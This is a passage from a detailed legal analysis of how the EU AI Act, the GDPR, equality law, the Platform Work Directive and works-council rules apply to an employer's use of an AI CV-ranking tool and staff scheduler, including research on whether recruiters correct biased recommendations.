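| Provision | Who must act | Who learns what | Applies from |
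|---|---|---|---|
| Article 50(1) | Provider of the chatbot | People who talk to it learn that it is an AI system, unless that is obvious | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 26(7) | Employer | Affected workers and their representatives learn, before use, that a high-risk system will be used on them | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 26(11) | Deployer | People about whom the system makes or helps to make decisions learn that they are subject to it | 2 December 2027 |
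| Article 86 | Deployer | People harmed by a decision can get an explanation of it | In practice, probably 2 December 2027 |

An automated interviewer that opens with "I am an AI assistant" satisfies Article 50, even if it does not disclose that it will also score the candidate's answers. Article 50(1) does not apply to the ranking tool, because the tool does not interact with applicants. Until December 2027, the AI Act lets the retailer rank 400 people without telling any of them.

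The chatbot duty falls on the chatbot's provider, so it applies to the retailer only if the retailer is that provider. Deployers have separate duties concerning deep fakes, emotion recognition and biometric categorisation, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations*. If the retailer made a recruitment video with a clone of its chief executive's voice, it would have to disclose that the voice was artificial. The Commission approved its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) less than two weeks before these duties began.

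Article 26(11) does not specify when, how or in how much detail an employer must tell applicants about the system. Recital 93 adds that employers should tell them the system's purpose, the type of decisions it makes and their right to an explanation. A sentence in the job advertisement and another on the application form would probably be enough. This notice would be most useful before people apply, when they can still decide how to write their CV.

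Article 26(7) requires employers that use a high-risk system at the workplace to inform workers and their representatives. It does not require their agreement, though labour law may give them a right to be consulted. The duty clearly covers a scheduler that ranks cashiers, and it would also cover the ranking tool if existing staff used the same process to apply for promotion. The wording fits self-employed platform workers badly, since the company is not their employer. They may have to rely on Article 26(11), which does not mention representatives.

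### Explaining a decision

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that a deployer bases on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, other than those for critical infrastructure. The right applies if the decision has legal effects or affects the person to a similar degree, and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must give a "clear and meaningful" explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

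An honest answer to an applicant ranked 143rd might be that the tool scored the CV at 58, that recruiters read only the top 20, and that lack of experience in managing staff lowered the score most. The retailer can easily supply the first two facts. The third depends on the software firm, because a language model that returns only a score does not show what lowered it, and any reason the model writes out may not be the real one. The retailer should ask the firm for a reliable way to explain scores before it buys the tool.

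The right is useful, but Article 86 sets no deadline for the answer and does not require the retailer to reconsider. It also applies only where other EU law does not already give the same right, so its relationship with Article 22 of the GDPR matters.

Article 86 has formally applied since August 2026, because the Omnibus did not postpone it. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. An applicant who relied on Article 86 before then would probably fail.

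### A softer duty to train staff

Article 4 already applies to employers and covers every AI system they use, not only the high-risk ones. It originally required providers and deployers to ensure, as best they could, "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff who work with AI. Since July 2026, they have only had to take measures to help staff develop that literacy, and they need not guarantee any particular level for any individual.

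In recital 8 of the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council explain that a strict duty did not suit every kind of company and especially burdened smaller ones. They asked the Commission and the member states to help through measures such as training and practical examples.

The change matters less than it seems for the retailer's recruiters, because from December 2027 Article 26(2) will require the people who oversee the ranking tool to have the necessary competence and training. An optional online course might satisfy Article 4 for office staff who use a chatbot to draft emails, but it would not be enough for someone who must notice when a ranking is wrong.

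### Who must assess the impact on fundamental rights?

Article 27 requires some deployers to assess how a high-risk system may affect people's fundamental rights before they first use it. The requirement covers bodies governed by public law, private companies that provide public services, and anyone who uses AI to score creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. An ordinary private employer like the retailer is in none of these groups, so it does not have to do the assessment.

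The rules on who must do a fundamental rights impact assessment can look arbitrary. A town council that ranks applicants for a librarian's job must do one, and the wording of Article 27 suggests that a private hospital that ranks nurses must too. A bank must do one for its credit-scoring system but not for its CV ranker, even if both systems discriminate in the same way. The Parliament's negotiating position of June 2023 would have covered almost every deployer of a listed high-risk system, but the final text does not.

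Employers that are covered must describe:

- the process in which they will use the system
- how long and how often they will use it
- the groups of people it is likely to affect
- the specific risks of harm to those groups
- how human oversight will work
- what they will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain

They must send the results to the market surveillance authority and update the assessment when something changes. They may reuse earlier assessments in similar cases, and may refer to their data protection impact assessment instead of repeating it.

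On 16 November 2026 the Commission published a draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment. The AI Office had prepared it with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights. The announcement, *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, invites comments until 15 January 2027 and says that deployers will have to use the final version. The retailer may benefit from filling it in voluntarily, because it will face the questions about affected groups and complaints anyway if the tool goes wrong.

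### How an employer becomes a provider

An employer can take on all of a provider's duties without writing any software. Article 25(1) describes three ways.

The simplest is rebranding, or putting one's own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market. A recruitment agency would do this if it offered the software firm's ranker to clients as its own product. The agency and the firm can agree by contract to divide the obligations differently. If the retailer only shows its logo on the web page where people upload their CVs, it has probably not rebranded the tool behind it, although the Act does not make this distinction.

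An employer also becomes a provider if it substantially modifies a high-risk system. Retraining the ranker on the retailer's own hiring records would probably count as a substantial modification if the firm had not planned for it in the conformity assessment. Choosing among settings the firm had tested would not count. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) notes that customers generally cannot modify off-the-shelf tools with a specific function this much.

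The third way an employer can become a provider is by changing the purpose of a system so that it becomes high-risk when it wasn't before. A company does this if it starts using a general chatbot to rank applicants. Data Protection Report also gives the example of creating an AI agent to sift CVs or manage performance. This is probably how most employers will become providers, because building such an agent may take only an afternoon and no programming. The person who builds it may not know that the company now needs technical documentation, a quality management system and a conformity assessment.

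Article 25(1), as worded, does not seem to make an employer a provider when it uses a high-risk tool for a different high-risk purpose. If the retailer uses the unaltered CV ranker to select its own staff for redundancy, it seems to remain a deployer, because the tool was already high-risk and nobody has modified it. This is strange, since the retailer is ignoring the tool's instructions and no one has assessed the tool for that use.

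When an employer becomes the provider, the original company stops being the provider of that specific system. The original company must still help the new provider with documentation and testing, unless it clearly ruled out high-risk uses in advance. The maker of a CV ranker cannot use this exception, because its product was high-risk from the start. An employer that modifies a ranker is entitled to more help than one that repurposes a chatbot, though it probably needs less. In both cases the original company may protect its trade secrets.

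### The maximum fines

Article 99 caps fines for breaching Article 26 or Article 50 at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The same cap applies when an employer that has become a provider breaches a provider's duties. The cap is €35 million or 7% for using a banned system, such as one that reads workers' emotions, and €7.5 million or 1% for giving authorities incorrect or misleading information.

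If the retailer has a turnover of €600 million, its maximum fine would be €18 million for failing to oversee the ranking tool and €42 million for using a banned one. For small and medium-sized firms and small mid-caps, the maximum is instead the lower of the fixed sum and the percentage of turnover. The 2024 version of Article 99 does not list Articles 4, 27 or 86 among the duties with a set maximum fine, so national law sets the penalties for breaching them.

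### Does human oversight work?

Much of the protection in Article 26 depends on a person noticing when the tool is wrong. Researchers have tested whether people do this in hiring decisions, and the results are discouraging.

The largest European test comes from the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany, half from human resources and half from banking. An earlier conference paper by the team, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, sets out the design.

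The researchers had more than 500 members of the public add up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for work. They used the results to train two systems that predicted how well an applicant would do. The "generic" system used gender and nationality, and strongly favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The "fair" system used neither. In mid-2023, each HR professional chose between applicants in 12 pairs, and earned more if a chosen applicant had done well. One third of the professionals had no AI, one third saw the fair system's grades and one third saw the generic system's. The bankers did a similar task about lending.

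Without either system, the professionals somewhat favoured women. This preference disappeared when they used the fair system, but the generic system led them to discriminate against women and Italians. They were no more likely to follow the fair system than the generic one, although the researchers had told them that relying on the generic one could lead them to discriminate.

The participants did not follow either system blindly. Even when one applicant's grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as aversion to algorithms rather than automation bias. But the participants overruled the systems partly to suit their own preferences, so their corrections did not cancel out the bias. An employer that counted how often its recruiters departed from the ranking would have concluded that oversight was working well.

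An American experiment found much closer agreement with the machine. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) recruited 575 people online and obtained usable data from 528. They gave participants five CVs at a time for one of 16 occupations. Two of the CVs belonged to equally qualified White men, two to equally qualified Black, Asian or Hispanic men, and one to someone plainly unsuitable. Participants had four minutes to pick three people to interview. If they avoided the unsuitable candidate, they had to choose two from one group and one from the other, which showed which group they preferred.

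The researchers simulated the recommendations. They based the "moderate" bias on how real language models ranked CVs, and made the "severe" bias total. For well-paid jobs, they estimated the following preferences.

| Recommendations | How often the AI favoured White candidates | How often people did |
|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately biased towards White candidates | 74% | 75% |
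| Moderately biased against them | 26% | 25% |
| Severely biased towards White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Severely biased against them | 0% | 9% |

People resisted the recommendations a little when the bias was total and hardly at all when it was realistic. In some conditions, even those who considered the recommendations poor or unimportant shifted towards them. Previous hiring experience made no detectable difference.

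These participants were not professional recruiters, and nothing depended on their choices. The design also made it easy to follow the AI. The four good candidates were about equally qualified, so participants could accept a recommendation without choosing a clearly weaker candidate, and nobody saw enough cases to notice a pattern. The professionals in Italy and Germany compared applicants who visibly differed, which may be why they followed the AI less. Real shortlisting involves some clear differences between applicants and many near-ties. In both experiments, biased recommendations biased the decisions of the people reviewing them, which is the finding that matters for Article 26.

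Evidence from real recruitment is a little more hopeful. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compared three ways of finding candidates on a working platform: recruiters searching the CV database, automated matching, and a combination of the two. The recruiters' own lists were fairer by gender than the purely automated ones, and more deliberation was associated with fairer results. But if recruiters chose how long to deliberate, the careful ones may have been fairer anyway. The study also looked at people searching for candidates themselves, which is a different task from checking a list made by a machine.

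### Training, time and the power to overrule

Training that only warns recruiters about biased AI will probably achieve little, since the professionals in the European experiment were shown such a warning. In interviews afterwards, participants asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule a recommendation. The retailer could give its recruiters specific rules, such as rereading any CV with a foreign diploma or a career break, regardless of its score.

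Wilson and colleagues also tried an implicit association test, a sorting exercise that employers sometimes use to make staff aware of unconscious stereotypes. People who took it before looking at CVs were up to 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job. This is promising, but the individual comparisons were not statistically significant. Aylin Caliskan, one of the researchers, warned in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) against placing all the responsibility on users.

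Time may matter as much as training. If a recruiter spends four minutes on each CV, reading the top 20 takes 80 minutes. Reading all 400 takes almost 27 hours, which would defeat the purpose of a ranking tool. But the recruiter could spend another 80 minutes reading 20 CVs drawn at random from the remaining 380. If the tool had wrongly ranked 19 good applicants below the top 20, that sample would include at least one of them about 65% of the time, and three such samples would do so about 96% of the time. Article 26 requires employers to give overseers "the necessary support", which should include time to read these samples.

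An employer can give recruiters formal authority to overrule the tool and still discourage them from using it. The professionals whom Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed saw themselves as representing their employer and did not want to challenge its guidelines. If a manager asks a recruiter to explain every departure from the ranking, but never any agreement with it, the recruiter will soon learn to agree. But people also overrule fair recommendations for bad reasons, so more overruling is not always better. The researchers recommend letting users justify their overrides and monitoring the results of the whole process. The retailer could record the reasons for a sample of decisions, including some that follow the ranking and some that depart from it, and have someone outside the recruitment team review them.

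Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, by the researchers behind the American experiment, argues that rules calling for a human in the loop fall short. Wilson and colleagues do not want to remove people from hiring, and their criticism is fair if a rule requires nothing more. Article 26 also requires monitoring, which could reveal a pattern that no recruiter would see in a single shortlist. But the retailer only has to monitor "on the basis of the instructions for use". If the software firm instructs customers to compare selection rates for men and women every quarter, the retailer has to do it. If the firm only tells them to watch for unusual results, the retailer could comply for years without ever making the comparison.

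## Which other laws protect applicants and workers from automated decisions?

The retailer's duties under Article 26 do not start until December 2027, but other laws already limit how it may rank people. Data protection law restricts fully automated decisions, and equality law prohibits discriminatory shortlists. Labour law may give the retailer's staff a say before it introduces the software. All of these laws will continue to apply alongside the AI Act.

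### Decisions without a human

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Recital 71 gives "e-recruiting practices without any human intervention" as an example. The EU's Court of Justice treats the article as a prohibition, so it applies even if nobody objects.

A company may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. A company that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person give their point of view, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

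A company might try to avoid Article 22 by having one firm calculate a score and another act on it. The Court ruled on this arrangement in December 2023 in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), a case about a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender turned someone down after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, which argued that only the lender had made a decision. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, and the German court had found that a low score led to refusal in almost every case. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would not have to explain the score to the borrower, and the lender would not be able to.

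The judgment concerned credit, so applying it to the CV ranker is an inference, but the 380 applicants whose CVs nobody opens have a strong case. The tool evaluates them automatically, and they lose the chance of a job because of their rank. The retailer could reply that a person chose to read only 20 CVs, but that person did not consider any of the 380 individually.

The 20 applicants on the shortlist have a weaker case, because a recruiter reads their CVs. They would have to show that the recruiter nearly always follows the scores, though the Court did not say what percentage counts as "strongly".

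The retailer is normally responsible for the ranking, since the software firm processes the CVs on the retailer's behalf. If the firm kept its own scores of jobseekers and sold them to several employers, it would be in SCHUFA's position.

The retailer would also struggle to use the exceptions. In guidelines adopted in 2018, the national data protection authorities accepted that automated shortlisting may be necessary when an employer receives tens of thousands of applications. But a recruiter could read 400 CVs in about 27 hours. Consent would also be hard to rely on, because applicants who fear that refusing will rule them out have not consented freely. The safest solution is for someone with the power to change the result to actually look at each application.

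Article 22 may also protect people who never apply. In its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings the national authorities together, accepts that a system's choice to show particular content to a user of an online platform may be a "decision" if the consequences are serious. A job site that never showed shop-manager vacancies to a qualified user might be making such a decision.

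### What an explanation must contain

When a decision falls under Article 22, the GDPR entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In February 2025, the Court explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), where a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check.

The Court held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step in the calculation is enough, because most people could not understand them. The Court suggested it might be enough to tell people how far different data about them would have changed the result.

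For the applicant ranked 143rd, a good explanation might be that two years' experience of managing staff would have raised the score from 58 to 74, enough for the shortlist. The retailer can find this out by rescoring a copy of the CV with that experience added. If the tool's scores vary between runs, the retailer should average many runs for both the original and the edited CV. Averaging 25 independent runs cuts the random error to a fifth of what it would be with a single run.

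Companies often refuse to explain automated decisions because they say the method is a trade secret. Under *Dun & Bradstreet*, they have to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the person's interest in an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy. The retailer therefore can't refuse an explanation just by saying that the software firm's method is confidential.

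This right is in one way wider than the right in Article 86 of the AI Act, because it already applies to tools that will be exempt from the high-risk rules. But it applies only if the decision falls under Article 22 of the GDPR. If a recruiter properly reviews every CV, the applicant may lose the right to an explanation of the logic, though not the right to a copy of her data. That copy should include her score and may include the recruiter's notes, because the Court held in *Nowak* (2017) that an examiner's comments are the candidate's personal data.

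### Enforcement in 2027 and a proposal to change the law

On 11 November 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) chose automated decision-making in recruitment as the topic of its sixth coordinated enforcement action, in which national data protection authorities examine the same issue together. The action will focus on tools that screen candidates, the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, and the related right of access. It will start during 2027, and authorities join voluntarily. It may produce the first Europe-wide picture of how employers use these tools, possibly before the AI Act's high-risk rules apply.

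In November 2025, the Commission proposed changing Article 22 through a separate bill, also called the Digital Omnibus, which is still before the legislature. The change would let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. The retailer's ability to read 400 CVs in 27 hours would then no longer count against it.

The change to Article 22 may not survive. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, found that the member states' first compromise text appeared to have dropped it. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* describes the main GDPR changes in that position and does not mention Article 22, which is consistent with EDRi's account but does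 not confirm it.

The European Parliament had not yet agreed on its position at that point. Two weeks earlier, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) had described its political camps as far apart. Article 22 stays in force unchanged until the two institutions agree on a text and adopt it.

In the same proposal, the Commission wants to let companies refuse access requests that people abuse for purposes other than protecting their data, which could matter more to applicants. An employer could claim that a rejected applicant looking for evidence of discrimination is doing this. The campaign group Liberties expects the change to make it harder for people to get their data. *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO* (Turki, 2026) reports a European Trade Union Institute study that concluded the proposal would weaken workers' data protection rights. Uber drivers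 have used access requests to defend their rights at work, and the proposal could make this harder for workers.

### Direct and indirect discrimination

EU equality law applies to hiring whether a person or a program makes the decision. Three directives prohibit employment discrimination based on sex, racial or ethnic origin, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation. They expressly cover selection criteria and recruitment conditions.

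*Direct* discrimination means treating someone less favourably than another person in a comparable situation because of a protected characteristic. If the ranking tool gives the same CV 71 points under a German name and 64 under a Turkish one, and the applicant misses out on an interview because of the lower score, that is surely direct discrimination. Employers can justify it only in narrow cases, such as a genuine requirement of the job, although the rules on age are looser.

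Indirect discrimination means using an apparently neutral criterion that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. Favouring applicants with an unbroken work history would probably qualify, because more women than men take time out to raise children. An employer can defend such a criterion by showing that it serves a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way of achieving it. If the employer could remove the dates from CVs and get an equally good shortlist with more women on it, it would have trouble showing that the criterion was necessary.

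Neither kind requires intent. The retailer can't defend itself by saying that it didn't know what the tool had learned or that the software firm built it.

The law offers weak protection against discrimination based on a combination of characteristics. In *Parris* (2016), which concerned age and sexual orientation, the Court held that combining two grounds creates no new category of discrimination if neither ground amounts to discrimination on its own. A tool that treated men and Black applicants fairly on average, but disadvantaged Black men, might therefore not count as discriminatory. Some of the audits found that language models disadvantaged Black men in particular.

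### Proving it

A rejected applicant rarely has proof of discrimination, so the EU anti-discrimination directives shift the burden of proof. If she establishes facts from which a court may presume discrimination, the employer must prove that it did not discriminate.

In *Danfoss* (1989), the Court applied this idea to a pay system that staff could not understand. The union had shown that men earned 6.85% more than women on average, so the Court required the employer to prove that its system did not discriminate. The same reasoning suits a ranking that nobody can explain, if the applicant can point to a gap in the results.

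It is uncertain how large the gap must be. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met a condition for protection against unfair dismissal, a ratio of 0.89. The Court did not think this gap was large enough on its face, though it said a smaller gap could count if it persisted over a long period. The ratio of 0.70 in the worked bias test is considerably stronger evidence, but applicants do not normally see such figures.

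*Meister* (C-415/10), decided in 2012, concerned Galina Meister, a Russian-born systems engineer who applied twice to a German company for a job as a software developer. The company rejected her both times without an interview or a reason. She suspected discrimination because of her sex, age and ethnic origin, and asked for the file of the person hired.

The Court held that EU equality law gave Meister no right to that information, or even to learn whether the company had hired anyone. But a national court could treat a refusal to give *any* information as one of the facts that suggest discrimination. It could also consider that the company never interviewed her, even though it did not dispute her qualifications. Meister lost because the German court did not find enough evidence to presume discrimination.

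*Meister* therefore gives the retailer a reason to answer questions, but does not give applicants the comparison they need. The GDPR doesn't either, because it entitles each person only to their own data.

The AI Act could help to fill this gap. From December 2027, a new high-risk tool's entry in the public database will include its instructions for use, with results for particular groups where appropriate. An applicant who found a ratio of 0.70 there could cite it in court. That possibility also gives vendors a reason to argue that publishing group results is not appropriate for their product. Older tools that are exempt will have no such entry.

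### Platform workers

People who work through apps are due to get more detailed protection under the Platform Work Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2831, which has a chapter on algorithmic management. The directive applies to companies that use automated systems to organise work that individuals do for customers, such as food delivery, rides or online tutoring. The chapter protects self-employed people as well as employees, though some of its provisions, such as those on health and safety, cover only employees. Its main rules are as follows.

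| Subject | What the platform must do |
|---|---|
| Data | Not process data on emotional or psychological state, private conversations, or anything collected while the person is not working or offering to work |
| Information | Tell workers which automated systems monitor them or make decisions about them, and what those systems take into account |
| Serious decisions | Have a human decide whether to restrict, suspend or close an account |
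| Explanation and review | Explain decisions, give written reasons for the most serious ones, and answer a request for review within two weeks |
| Oversight | Evaluate the effects of automated decisions at least every two years, with workers' representatives involved |

Some of these rules go further than the AI Act. The Act bans emotion recognition at work only when the system uses biometric data, but a platform may not process data on a worker's emotional state even if it comes from typed messages. The data rules also protect people as soon as the recruitment procedure begins.

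The Commission's guidelines describe a tutoring platform that automatically closes a tutor's account after repeated low ratings. Under the directive's rule on serious decisions, a person would have to make that decision. The platform would have to give the tutor written reasons no later than the day the closure takes effect. If the tutor asked for a review and the decision turned out to infringe their rights, the platform would have to correct it or pay compensation.

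The directive takes effect through national law, and all but four of the 27 member states missed the deadline of 2 December 2026 to implement it, according to Stawiska (2026) in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*. Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*, names the four as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had implemented parts of it, and about ten other states had finished consultations or published plans. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, had counted only three states that had implemented it, leaving out Lithuania.

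Germany is among the member states that missed the deadline. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) reports that only weeks before the deadline, the Bundesrat, which represents the German states, had to call on the government to present a draft bill.

On the day of the deadline, the Commission urged member states to implement the directive "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). Until member states implement it, a courier generally cannot rely on the directive in court against a private platform, though the GDPR still applies. About 43 million people in the EU work through platforms.

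The retailer's cashiers get none of these rights because the retailer is not a platform, even if their scheduler works much like a delivery app. Some people want the EU to adopt similar rules for all workers.

### Works councils and consultation

Since 2002, an EU directive has required larger employers to inform and consult workers' representatives about decisions likely to lead to substantial changes in how work is organised. Depending on the country, it covers companies with at least 50 employees or workplaces with at least 20. Introducing software that sets the rota and scores cashiers would probably count as a substantial change. Consultation means a real exchange of views, but the employer can usually go ahead without the representatives' agreement.

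In Germany, works councils elected by employees have much stronger powers. Under section 87 of the Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the council's agreement to introduce technology designed to monitor workers' behaviour or performance. The Federal Labour Court applies this rule to any technology capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation board with a neutral chair decides. A works council that has to assess an AI system may also bring in an expert at the employer's expense.

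The works council clearly has a say over the scheduler. The CV ranker evaluates applicants rather than staff, but its logs record whether each recruiter follows the ranking, so the employer could use it to monitor recruiters. These logs, which the AI Act encourages providers to keep, could therefore give the council a say over the ranker too. General guidelines for selecting staff also need the council's agreement, including those that an AI system helped to draw up.

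These powers have limits. In January 2024, the Hamburg labour court let a company allow its staff to use ChatGPT through private accounts without the works council's agreement, because the company could not see what staff did in those accounts. Many workplaces also have no works council.

Spain relies more on information. Since 2021, workers' representatives have had the right to know the parameters and rules behind algorithms that affect working conditions or access to jobs. *Spain forces employers to tell staff about workplace algorithms* (Rijo, 2026) describes Royal Decree 723/2026, a new measure that gives firms 30 working days to answer requests from existing workers.

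Article 2(11) of the AI Act allows the EU and its member states to keep or introduce laws that are more favourable to workers where employers use AI, and to allow collective agreements that do the same. A German works agreement could, for example, require recruiters to always read a random sample of low-ranked CVs.

The article refers to the use of AI by employers. A state that made software firms pass an extra test before selling a CV ranker would probably go beyond what it allows, because the Act sets common rules for sales across the Union. The article also refers to workers, not applicants, so it is debatable how far it covers national rules that protect only applicants.

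### One rejected applicant

Suppose the applicant ranked 143rd lives in Germany and receives her rejection on 1 December 2026. She has managed a shop before, but she spent three years at home with her children. She suspects the tool ranked her lower because of those years.

Her cheapest option is to write to the retailer. She can ask for her data, including the score, and for an explanation of the ranking. If nobody read her CV, she can also argue that the retailer broke Article 22 and ask for a person to consider it. Asking for a person to consider her CV is her only realistic chance of getting the job, but it is unlikely to help much if someone else has already signed the contract. The retailer has a month to answer her request for data and can extend this by two months if the request is complex.

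She may not be able to wait that long if she wants to claim discrimination. Germany's equality act, as adopted in 2006, gave rejected applicants two months to make a claim in writing. On that timetable, she must claim by 1 February 2027, but the retailer's answer could arrive as late as 1 March, so she might have to claim before she knows her score.

If she sues, she will need more than her own score to show that the tool disadvantages women or that the retailer is hiding something. A complete refusal to answer would help her, as *Meister* suggests. If she wins, the court can award compensation but cannot make the retailer hire her. If she would not have got the job even without discrimination, the 2006 act caps compensation for non-material harm at three months' pay, which is €10,200 at €3,400 a month.

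She can also complain to the data protection authority for free. The authority can inspect the tool, order the retailer to use it differently, and impose a fine, but it cannot award her damages. She would have to go to court for damages and prove that the breach harmed her. An equality body can advise her on the discrimination claim, and in some countries it can bring cases itself.

The retailer's works council does not represent her, but it may be willing to listen. It could ask why nobody reads the low-ranked CVs and press for a change before the next vacancy. A union or campaign group could also help rejected applicants request their scores and pool them. With enough scores, they could check whether women with career breaks scored lower than men with similar experience, which no applicant could discover alone.

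## Do the rules protect workers too little or burden firms too much?

Labour lawyers and trade unions argue that the AI Act does too little for people like the applicant ranked 143rd. Software firms, employers and some governments argue that it costs too much. Both complaints can be true, because a duty can take up months of a vendor's time without improving anyone's chance of a job.

### A market law applied to work

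Labour lawyers' main criticism of the Act starts with its legal basis. The Act rests mainly on Article 114 of the EU's founding treaties, which lets the Union harmonise national rules so that products and services can move freely. Cristofolini (2024), in *Navigating the impact of AI systems in the workplace*, therefore classes the Act as primarily a market law, although the Parliament added more about fundamental rights.

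The software firm defines the tool's purpose, judges its risks before the sale and writes the manual that the retailer must follow. But much of the harm depends on what happens later in the workplace. Cristofolini gives the example of a device meant to keep drivers safe that an employer uses to monitor them. Stress from constant monitoring also builds up slowly and varies between workers, so there may never be a single event that looks serious enough to count as harm.

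Data protection law leaves a similar gap. *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (Aloisi and De Stefano, 2026) points out that a system can comply with the GDPR and still impose unreasonable targets. The retailer's software could measure every cashier accurately, using only lawful data, and set a scanning speed that few people can keep up for eight hours. The paper also cites a study by Eurofound, an EU agency, that associates algorithmic performance monitoring with strain and exhaustion. Like the EU-OSHA survey, the study doesn't prove that the software causes them.

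The usual reply is that other laws deal with these harms, and Cristofolini accepts much of this argument. A 1989 directive on health and safety already requires employers to prevent risks from new technology, train staff to use it safely and consult them about its effects on their health. On this view, a scanning target that exhausts workers is unlawful whatever the AI Act requires of the software.

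The strength of this reply depends on the country and the workplace. A German works council can delay the retailer's scheduling system, but a shop with no council or union may have nobody to consult. *AI at Work* (Lazaro Cabrera and Maier, 2025), a brief from the European office of the Center for Democracy and Technology, describes EU consultation law as a patchwork. The GDPR may also become less useful to workers if the legislature adopts the proposed limits on access requests. Social Europe's *The Digital Omnibus* warns that these limits would also affect requests that unions support.

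### Informed but not consulted

During the negotiations on the Act, the European Parliament wanted employers to consult workers' representatives and seek an agreement with them before introducing a high-risk system. The final Act requires employers only to inform them. Recital 92 mentions duties to consult, but these already exist under other laws. Yusifli writes that workers often encounter AI systems only after the decision to use them has been made, and have few ways to contest the results.

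Employers could fairly object that consultation takes time and that representatives may block useful software, but limited evidence suggests that firms can consult workers without losing the benefits of the software. Aloisi and De Stefano report an OECD experiment in three German firms, in which consulting workers preserved the productivity gains from new technology and improved the quality of jobs, though three firms are too few to settle the matter.

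Unions also have little influence over the technical standards that will spell out the Act's requirements. They can take part through the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), but Wolters Kluwer's *The EU's AI Act* notes that they have no vote. Cristofolini adds that they often lack the money and expertise to participate, while industry does most of the drafting. A standard on bias testing could therefore determine what vendors check for with little input from anyone who represents the people being ranked.

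### Self-assessment and the exceptions

Cristofolini also objects that the same firm assesses a tool's risks and certifies it as compliant. But if every tool had to go to an outside assessor, there would probably be too few assessors. When the EU tightened its rules on medical devices, there were too few approved assessors, and in 2023 the legislature had to extend the deadlines by several years. The shortage would probably be worse for hiring tools, because assessors would need to understand both language models and discrimination law. Selective audits by an outside body look more sensible for now, starting with the tools that rank the most people.

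The criticism of the exceptions in Article 6(3) has weakened since the legislature adopted the Act. Lazaro Cabrera and Maier call the exceptions one of the Act's key shortcomings, but the profiling rule and the Commission's draft guidelines leave little room to apply them to tools that score people. Yusifli accepts that the final text contains safeguards against large-scale misuse of the exceptions. The bigger gap is software that is not on the Act's high-risk list or is too simple to count as AI.

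Cristofolini feared that the Act's ban on emotion recognition in the "workplace" would leave out job applicants. According to Lazaro Cabrera and Maier, the Commission's guidelines on banned practices extend the ban to recruitment, so a vendor can't defend a tool that reads applicants' faces by arguing that applicants are not employees yet. But the guidelines also allow emotion recognition in staff training if the results do not reach the personnel department or affect anyone's career. Lazaro Cabrera and Maier note that the Act contains no such exception.

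The exemption of most private employers from the fundamental rights impact assessment is harder to defend, and Cristofolini finds it inexplicable. Cost, the obvious explanation, is a weak reason for exempting a retailer with 3,000 staff and a turnover of €600 million, because the legislature could have exempted only small employers.

### The missing route to compensation

The AI Act gives people a right to complain and, in some cases, a right to an explanation, but no right to damages. Lazaro Cabrera and Maier add that the authority that receives a complaint has no duty under the Act to investigate or even reply.

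In September 2022 the Commission proposed a separate law on damages, the AI Liability Directive, which would have helped claimants in two ways. A court could have ordered the provider or user of a high-risk system to disclose evidence about it to someone with a plausible claim. If the claimant then proved that the defendant had broken a relevant duty, the court could under certain conditions have presumed that the breach caused the system's output. The Commission said the directive would make compensation easier to get in cases such as discrimination in AI-assisted recruitment.

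In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the bill because it saw no prospect of agreement. The EU's new Product Liability Directive does not fill the gap. It treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but people cannot claim for discrimination or purely financial loss alone.

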